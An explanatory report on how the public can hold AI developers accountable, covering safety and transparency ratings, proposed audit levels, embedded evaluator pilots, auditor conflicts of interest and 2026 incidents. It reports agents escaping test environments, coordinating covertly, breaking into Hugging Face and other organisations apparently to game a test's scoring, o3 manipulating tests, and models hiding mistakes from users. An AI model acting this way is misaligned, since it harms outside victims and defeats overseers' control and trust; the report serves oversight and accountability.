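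Careful readers can still learn a lot by comparing documents. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi points out that Anthropic describes the same change to its biological threat model as a clarification in the Opus 4.8 card and as a revision in its safety framework. He argues that the new wording makes the threshold harder to reach and so weakens the policy. Anyone can look up the two passages, but judging whether he is right about their effect takes some expertise.

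### Grades from the AI Safety Index

Few people have time to do this for every company, so several organisations turn the documents into scores. The best known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The summer 2026 edition grades nine companies in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

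The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, from published documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven reviewers then graded the companies. Six are academics, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing. The seventh, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. Reviewers graded only the domains they knew about and decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

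| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score (maximum 4.3) | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | B- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
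| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | D- | F |

The top three have been in the same order since the summer 2025 edition, when Anthropic had a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-. Small changes in letter grades don't mean much. OpenAI missed the 2.3 points required for a C+ by 0.02, and parts of the institute's text still give it a C+. The 2026 edition also has a new reviewer and two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so a company's grade could change even if its conduct didn't.

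The reviewers' specific findings are more useful than the letter grades. No company had run a controlled trial to measure how much its flagship model would help people do harm. Almost none had independent experts review its safety tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay outside testers, which limits the testers' independence. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. The reviewers also criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders override its Safety Advisory Group.

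Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral publishes its models for others to download, so it can't monitor every user as OpenAI can. It could still publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy, but it had published neither. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said Mistral had ignored repeated requests to answer the survey.

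### Scores from the Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, uses 100 indicators to measure only whether a company discloses particular facts, such as the energy it used for training, the results of its risk tests, or how many people use its products. In the latest edition, from December 2025, the average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Meta were in the middle. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release.

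The average score was 58 in 2024, but part of the fall since then comes from a change of method. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the team updated the indicators and made several of them stricter. The team also scored some companies for the first time. Some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37, but it is unclear how much of each fall comes from the stricter indicators.

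### Could a company raise its grade just by publishing more?

A company can raise its score on the Transparency Index by disclosing more, because the index measures openness. It can earn a point for disclosing what it pays the people who produce its training data, even if it pays them badly. In 2024, companies released new information on 16.6 indicators on average, which accounted for much of that year's improvement. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports for the index scored considerably higher than those that left it to the researchers. IBM's score of 95 therefore means that customers can find out a great deal about its model, but it doesn't show that the model is safer than Anthropic's.

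The Safety Index includes benchmarks of how models behave and a record of harm, neither of which a company can improve by publishing a document. But most of its evidence comes from the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify their claims, has to assume that official reports are true, and finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

By a rough calculation, xAI could raise its overall grade from an F to about a D without changing its models if it improved its information-sharing grade from a D to Anthropic's B+. That would add about 2.3 points in one of six domains, or nearly 0.4 points overall. The ten indicators in this domain include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement against building superintelligence that the institute organised. With equal weights, each indicator would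 count for only a sixtieth of the overall grade, but a company's safety grade shouldn't depend on whether it agrees with the institute grading it.

Publishing more can also expose a company to criticism. OpenAI was the only company to reveal when its outside testing took place relative to its internal use of a model, and it admitted that the testing finished only after staff were using the model widely. The reviewers criticised this delay, but they could not criticise the other companies as specifically because those companies had not disclosed their timing.

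Readers can't calculate how far the seven reviewers agreed, because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, but their comments show some disagreement. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted in the companies' favour that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. Publishing each grade without the reviewer's name would show whether the reviewers generally agreed on a C or whether it was an average of B and D. Agreement is easier with yes-or-no indicators. In the first Transparency Index, in 2023, two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on about 85 per cent of the scores. That index has also had a possible conflict of interest, because Kevin Klyman, one of its lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team says it had finalised all the scores by then.

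### What may a company keep secret?

Security is a good reason for a developer to withhold details of how it stores its model's weights or how someone could get round its safeguards, at least until it has fixed the weakness. Security isn't a reason to hide whether an outside expert has inspected the defences or whether anyone has stolen a model.

A developer that tests whether its model can provide dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen, shouldn't publish the questions or the model's best answers. It can still publish how many questions it asked, who graded the answers, how experts did on the same questions, and whether the result crossed the threshold in its safety framework.

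Trade secrets cover the design of a model and the methods and data that made it better than its rivals. If competitors could copy these, companies would have less reason to invest in research. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, but IBM sells mainly to other businesses and isn't competing to build the most capable model, so disclosure may hurt it less. Commercial secrecy is a much weaker reason for withholding safety results. A patient who learns that a model gives bad advice about blood thinners could avoid serious harm, and a rival would gain little from the same information.

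Developers also have to protect their users' conversations, which they sometimes turn into tests. And they may need to keep test questions secret so that later models can't learn the answers in training. Either reason justifies hiding the questions from the public, but not from an auditor with private access.

### When nobody has to respond

A company could publish everything it safely can and still not be accountable in Bovens's sense. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in 2018 that transparency has little point if the people who see a problem can't do anything about it. They also warned that too much information can hide what matters. A clinic manager who opens a system card will find dozens of charts, and may not notice that the test she needs is missing. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an outside project, turns system cards into trading cards so that people can compare companies and spot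 the gaps. That makes the information easier to find, but the manager still can't make a company run the missing test.

The ratings have the same weakness, because no company has to do what the Safety Index's reviewers recommend. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on industry-wide incentives. Wan and colleagues suspect that the big developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but see little benefit in a high one.

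Disclosure helps people who have power over a company. A large customer can refuse to buy a model until it sees a missing result, a legislator can make a voluntary report compulsory, and a court can compare what a company published with what its staff knew. Specific claims are the most useful for this. If OpenAI reported 34 serious flags but its records showed 340, the statement would be false, whereas a claim that Astra is "better aligned" would be much harder to disprove.

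Critics also say that companies publish safety reports as advertising. One of the Safety Index's reviewers used the term "safety-washing" for companies presenting their products as safer than others when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. Companies do consider their reputations. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, OpenAI opened a public page of safety results in response to claims that it wasn't taking safety seriously.

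But a company can have a selfish reason for publishing a true result, and the page lets outsiders follow results that OpenAI used to report only when it launched a model. It matters more whether a company also publishes results that make its product look worse. OpenAI did so in the Astra card, where it included AISI's simulated attacks and admitted that the model had become harder to monitor, both of which an advertiser would have left out. Readers still can't tell whether OpenAI had worse results that it didn't publish.

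## Can independent auditors verify what companies claim?

To find out whether OpenAI left bad results out of a system card, someone has to look at the results it didn't publish. In other industries, independent auditors do this. A company shows them its unpublished records, and they tell outsiders whether its public statements are true. AI companies have worked with outside testers for years, but testing a model is a much smaller job than auditing the company that made it.

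### Testing a model and auditing a company

A tester gives a model questions or tasks and examines what it does, as the university hospital did when it put its own medical questions to the clinic's chatbot. An auditor would ask the developer for the records behind its claim that the model answers 98 per cent of medical questions safely. She would check whether the developer's staff had left out any bad results, and whether the clinic was using the version they had tested. She would also read the release committee's minutes and ask its members why they voted as they did.

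The tests of Astra showed that even good testers have trouble predicting how a model will behave in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results get less accurate as testers move from a single model to groups of AI agents.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for going further. It defines an audit as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep, secure access to information that isn't public. The audit would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, the theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could gain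 work if companies adopted the plan.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because an audit can be right about one model and wrong about the danger. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The company has a riskier model that the auditors never saw, such as an internal one with more permissions than the public product.
- Someone changes a filter or gives the model a new tool after the audit.
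- Each part of a system is safe alone, but the parts are dangerous together.
- The company protects its public service well but stores the model's weights carelessly, so a thief could run the model without any safeguards.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit that lasts three weeks can't justify as much confidence as one that lasts three years. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, so readers can tell how much an auditor checked and how much she took on trust.

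| Level | What the auditors can see | Duration | How much confidence a favourable result gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Several versions of one system, its written reasoning and a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | The system has no glaring problems, provided the company's statements are true |
| 2. Moderate | Some of the inner workings of key systems, samples of training and test logs, decision records, and staff in several departments | At least several months | The auditors checked the main claims themselves, but could miss deliberate concealment |
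| 3. High | All models and training data, and any process, decision or safety-related message | Several years | The conclusion is very likely true, unless the company is a highly sophisticated cheat |
| 4. Very high | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections of buildings and hardware | Continuous | The conclusion stands even if a well-funded company is trying hard to deceive the auditors |

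At the first level, an auditor might report that three weeks of tests produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second, she might report that she had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. Neither level is likely to expose fraud, such as a developer hiding a dangerous model from the auditors.

The paper recommends the first level as a minimum for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Auditors can already work at the first level, and METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI was one of the earliest examples. According to the paper, the second would be practical by the middle of 2026 if companies invested in protecting their secrets. The third and fourth need technology that doesn't exist yet, such as reliable ways to prove what a company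 has used its chips for. The fourth might one day let the United States and China check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI.

The paper estimates that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a second-level audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These estimates are very uncertain, but the sums are small for companies that spend billions on computing power.

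### What can outside testers see today?

Brundage and colleagues found that in December 2025 most outside evaluators had no more access to a model than an ordinary customer. They rarely examined how the company made decisions, and they usually tested the model only once, although companies often changed their systems afterwards. System cards sometimes left out the evaluators' names or methods. Evaluators who did get special access usually worked under confidential contracts, and the developer strongly influenced the timing, scope and publication of their work.

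Two government bodies have had better access than most auditors. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would receive major new models before and after release and work with the companies on reducing risks. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with the American institute. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies have let government testers see some models' written reasoning and some internal documents, and both institutes have found problems that developers fixed before release. But the public can rarely read the agreements, so it usually can't find out how long the testers had or whether the company could veto a finding.

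METR has explained its terms more fully. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company provided its most capable internal model, the model's unedited written reasoning, and information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies approved which confidential facts the public report could include, so readers can't know which facts they withheld. This is closer to an audit than a test before a product launch, because METR assessed the companies and plans to repeat the exercise whether or not they release anything.

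Outside testing can settle little when the testers have too little time, as with OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and both government institutes, had received early versions of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR had less time to test o3 than it had for an earlier model, o1. METR expected that o3 would have scored higher with more testing effort. It had also noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour.

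METR's results were therefore a minimum estimate of o3's capabilities. They could neither confirm nor refute the claim that o3 was safe, and METR concluded that testing before release is not enough on its own. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. Its survey answer could be accurate and still give readers too much confidence, because a list of testers doesn't show how long each had to test the model.

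### Evaluators inside the companies

The pledges Dario Amodei and Sam Altman made in September 2026 were meant to solve this problem by giving outsiders roughly the access an employee has. Amodei made his on 12 September. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting company Accenture as the first partner. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would lead the work. Evaluators would be able to watch models in training, follow release decisions, speak directly to staff, report incidents and check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it.

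OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the arrangements in the assessors' own words. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reprints OpenAI's description of the others.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Terms |
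|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site |
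| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |

The assessors can see material that outsiders normally can't, including source code, training data and unfinished models. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but Apollo may then explain how much weaker the evidence looks without it.

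The rules about employees are much tighter. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo has to involve OpenAI before talking substantively with anyone OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, which is important because readers can then draw their own conclusions. Financial auditors have a comparable practice, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to assume the worst when a company withholds access without a good reason.

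Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation wouldn't give the company so much control over its own scrutiny. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the article's criticism relies on terms that anyone can read. OpenAI admitted that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

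OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to give more access over time. Access to internal messages is at the third level of Brundage and colleagues' scheme, so critics who want it are asking for more than most people thought practical at the start of the year. But Altman had promised "employee-like access", and an employee can read Slack and talk to colleagues without asking permission. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but he points out that OpenAI linked them to the White House accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge.

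Apollo's pilot seems to fall between the first two levels set out in *Frontier AI Auditing*. It lasts long enough for the second level and includes the right kind of technical records. But the second level also requires auditors to examine how the company makes decisions, and to interview people in security, policy and product teams as well as researchers. None of the four assessors has that task, so even four favourable reports wouldn't show that OpenAI as a whole manages its risks well.

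Employees also have to feel safe talking to evaluators. In October, OpenAI fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes his account. Either way, the dismissals may make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators such as Apollo.

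### Who pays the auditor?

Anthropic itself is paying for Accenture's work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that the company wants the money to come from pooled or government funds in the long term. On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter about the independence of embedded evaluators. They said an evaluator shouldn't be owned or governed by a frontier AI company, do other significant business with one, or take payment that depends on its findings.

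Accenture appears to fail the second condition. Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture nine months earlier, along with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. If Faculty's evaluators reported that Claude was dangerous, they would hurt a product their colleagues sell. The people at Faculty may well be honest and skilled, but the public cannot tell whether a favourable report reflects what they found or a reluctance to criticise Claude.

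Financial auditing has a long history of conflicts of interest. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding huge debts, and Andersen went out of business soon afterwards. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred audit firms from selling many other services to companies they audit, put independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor, and created a board to inspect auditors. American rules now also forbid audit firms from running joint businesses with clients, but they don't apply to AI evaluators.

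The reforms didn't end the failures. In 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion on its books probably didn't exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. Germany then limited how long a listed company can keep the same auditor and made auditors liable for larger sums.

Credit ratings more closely resemble a verdict on an AI model, because investors see a grade but seldom the analysis behind it. Bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their highest grade to thousands of securities based on risky mortgages. The official US inquiry found that Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Congress responded by requiring yearly inspections of the agencies and more disclosure of their methods, but issuers still pay for the ratings.

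Experimental evidence suggests that audits can improve when companies no longer choose and pay their own auditors. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they visited then cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the new payment system. The results also may not carry over to AI, because judging a language model is much harder than measuring smoke.

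Brundage and colleagues propose several of the same remedies for AI. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and answer to a body that could revoke their accreditation. At the third level and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. AI companies could start on part of this without a new law by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors.

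METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and Anthropic has been discussing an arrangement in which METR would use its own funds. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still questions METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR also depends on the companies for access, which they can withdraw. An auditor that assesses only a handful of developers would lose much of its work if one of them denied it access, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them even if they don't pay it. Only a right of access that the developer can't withdraw would remove that reason, and no voluntary pilot includes one.

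### Too few experts

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. Anthropic's share alone, about $200 million a year, could pay for up to 200 second-level audits annually at the paper's lowest estimate. But enough auditors would be hard to find, because few people understand how developers train the largest models, and most of them work for developers. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) notes that leading researchers could earn nearly $1 million a year in the private sector, far more than a government institute can pay.

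Evaluators can use AI to review more material. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, did this when they reviewed the Hugging Face attack in six days on site, but they admitted that their AI agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. The shortage also makes independence harder. If only a few groups are competent, a rule that excludes everyone with ties to a developer may exclude nearly everyone, and the groups that remain will probably share the same blind spots.

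Government inspectors could solve some of these problems, since they don't depend on companies for business. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless prefer private auditors under public supervision, because they think most governments would struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology. They also don't want a single institution to control all AI oversight. Some of them work for private evaluators, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but governments do find it hard to match private salaries. Private auditors still need oversight, and Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit body modeled on the American board that inspects financial auditors. The government would approve its standards.

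### What reaches the public?

Auditors have to keep most of what they learn confidential, for the same reasons a developer may leave some details out of a system card. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board, and in some cases to regulators, and publishing a shorter version. The patient on warfarin would then learn something like "the auditors found no serious problems with the developer's medical tests". She couldn't check this herself and might read too much into it.

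Accountants use the term "expectations gap" because the public tends to believe that an audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. An AI audit could mislead people in the same way if a company advertised that it had "passed" without adding that the auditors spent three weeks on one model and took the company's word for the rest. The public version of an audit report should therefore state who paid the auditors, what they examined, the level of assurance, anything they asked to see and didn't get, and which later changes would make the result out of date. Apollo has the right to describe the limits of its own work, which covers some of this.

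An assessor at OpenAI can report a serious flaw but can't stop a release, so the pilots provide verification but not yet accountability in Bovens's sense. The pilots could support accountability if the findings went to a body that had to respond, such as a committee of independent directors. The White House accord calls for a board committee of this kind but doesn't require it to make its decisions public.

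### Does passing an audit make a company less responsible?

When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, it said that embedded evaluators "do not reduce our accountability" and that it remained responsible for the safety of its models. It is right about its duties. A developer that hires someone to check whether it is looking for dangerous medical advice still has to look for it. Similarly, Sarbanes-Oxley requires a company's chief executive and finance chief to certify the accounts themselves, even though an outside firm audits them.

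An audit can affect how much blame a developer deserves, because blame depends on what the developer knew and how much care it took. If competent auditors with full access had examined the developer's tests and found them sound, the developer would have a better defence when the chatbot recommended ibuprofen. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to provide this kind of evidence in court. But a careful developer is no more to blame if it wasn't audited, though its care will be harder to prove.

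How much a favourable audit proves also depends on who set its limits. OpenAI could reasonably cite a favourable report from Transluce as evidence about its alignment tests, but not about its security or release decisions, which Transluce isn't examining. A company that kept auditors away from a problem can't use their silence about it as an excuse. If a developer ignores a warning from its auditors, that counts against the developer just as ignoring its own safety team would.

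Auditors who do their work badly can share the blame. If they approved the medical tests without reading them, they would have breached a duty to the patient as well as to the developer, because she is one of the people their verdict was supposed to protect. The developer would have a partial excuse if it had given the auditors everything they asked for and had good reason to trust them, but much less of one if it had picked them because they were easy to satisfy.

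## How does the public find out when something goes wrong?

An auditor who spends six weeks at a developer misses most of what its models do in a year. If an AI agent breaks into somebody's computers while no auditor is watching, the public will hear about it only if someone notices, works out which company the agent came from, and tells people. In 2026, agents from several developers reached outside systems without permission, mostly during tests. The public heard about one attack within days, but other incidents did not become public for months. In at least one of those, the developer had known and kept quiet.

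### Who knew what about the attack on Hugging Face?

Hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing how well its models could hack. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

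OpenAI's own technical report describes several warnings before the attack. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were getting onto the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and noticed the messages, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

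The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and on 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent was responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company didn't know whose agent it was and had reported the attack to law enforcement.

OpenAI didn't know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this message to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August.) After a further alert on 19 July, OpenAI began a new investigation and found Hugging Face login credentials among files its agents had stored. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two while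 dealing with the attack, which is how OpenAI learned that its own agents were probably the attackers. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July.

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to understand what had happened, and one more day to tell the public. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* makes OpenAI sound slower to disclose the attack than it was, because for most of that time it didn't yet know.

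It is harder to say when OpenAI should have known. Some of its staff had recognised the agents' message board by 27 June, two weeks before the attack. Yet OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents weren't aware of the board or of how much the agents' messages mattered. Their lack of knowledge doesn't excuse the company any more than skipping a safety test would. Its responsibility depends on whether a careful company would have passed the information on to them, and OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

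OpenAI also says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed this. If it's true, it weakens any claim that the attack was unavoidable, because OpenAI already had similar monitoring for its internal coding agents but hadn't extended it to most of its research.

### What came out afterwards

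In its 21 July announcement, which it called preliminary, OpenAI (2026) did not mention the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. Other companies soon asked for more details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the attack, and that the company promised a technical report without giving a date. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted the victim's detailed account with the short update OpenAI had just posted.

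OpenAI published its 37-page report on 26 August, 36 days after the announcement. METR and Redwood published their 91 pages the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Five weeks is reasonable for an investigation this complicated, and OpenAI gave some updates in between. Announcing the attack before fully understanding it probably made sense, because other companies could then start checking their own systems.

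Because OpenAI spoke early, some of its first account turned out to be wrong or misleading. It described one of the models as "pre-release", which suggested that customers would soon be using it. A week later it explained that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. The first account also said the agents had broken in to get the answers to their test. METR, which is outside the company, read more than 1,000 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked, so that they could fool it.

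METR and Redwood couldn't correct everything, because OpenAI decided what they would investigate. Their work covered 26 June to 13 July, concentrating on the last week. It left out the earlier incidents, the later damage to OpenAI's own systems, and how OpenAI investigated the attack. They didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out. As a result, the public knows a good deal from independent researchers about what the agents did, but the company's blame depends on when its staff saw the warnings and what its leaders were told, and the public has only OpenAI's account of both.

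### How long did the public wait?

The table compares the attack on Hugging Face with four other cases from 2026. "Unknown" means that no date has been established.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the victim was told | When the public was told | Who broke the news | Delay from event to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July, after alerts on 27 June and 5 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face | 5 days; 10 days until OpenAI was named |
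| German wiki (OpenAI) | Spring | Unknown, but before the press reports | Unknown | Early September | Outside researchers and Reuters | About 3 to 6 months |
| Australian government healthcare database (OpenAI) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 23 September | Unknown | Unknown |
| Three outside organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Between 21 and 30 July | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic | Up to 4 months |
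| Meta's case | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 8 August | Meta | Months |

OpenAI's announcement of a breach prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found that its models had broken into three outside companies, according to Freedman and Hadfield's *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026). The break-ins happened because a contractor had given a test environment internet access by mistake. The models took data from one company and left malware at another, and nobody detected the breaches at the time. The breaches dated back to April, and Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

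Anthropic announced the breaches within nine days of OpenAI's announcement, but the organisations had been exposed for up to four months. The short delay after discovery deserves some credit, though it makes little difference to the organisations, which needed to know in April that someone had been in their systems. Even an honest developer can't report what its agents have done if it doesn't check.

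The German wiki case is different because OpenAI did know. Its agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a disused German-language site, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* carries a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew about the episode and chose not to disclose it. The company later said it had made that choice because the posts didn't amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

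Both positions have some merit. Nobody seems to have lost money or data, and a company that announced every odd thing its models did would bury the important cases. The Next Web adds that the European code of practice OpenAI has signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki incident doesn't fit neatly into either category. But OpenAI's agents had taken over someone else's site, and the owner had a claim to hear about it even if the damage was small. The episode was also a sign that agents could get out of OpenAI's test environments and act on the open internet. If the public had heard about it in the spring, companies such as Hugging Face would have had some warning before July.

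News reports of an AI incident can leave basic questions unanswered. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, a lawsuit by four campaign groups against five AI developers, cites press reports of 23 September that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to an Australian health database. Patients whose records might be in the database would want to know when the agent got in, what it saw, and how long OpenAI waited before telling the Australian government.

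### The dispute over 80 incidents

When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, it said the company had told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. The state says this is far more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers have found, and that OpenAI has told it little else. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents", according to Reuters.

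Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, replied that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that "every major AI lab" had found. He added that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to. In his statement to NPR, he neither disputed the figure nor explained why it differed from the public record.

The difference is hard to measure. By mid-September OpenAI had disclosed nine cases, six in published reports of misbehaving models and three by acknowledging the attack on Hugging Face, the German wiki and a break-in at RubyGems, a library of software packages. It had also mentioned a few accounts on other services that its agents had used without permission, and further cases came out later. The total still seems to fall well short of 80, but the two lists may not count the same things. One of the six reports concerns models that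 hid mistakes from users, which California might not count as a loss of control.

The total also depends on what counts as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents, and Bonta counts it once. The campaign groups' complaint cites reports that developers were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of cases in which their models had acted without human direction. Counting agents or messages could produce a much larger number than 80 from the same events, and grouping related events could produce a smaller one.

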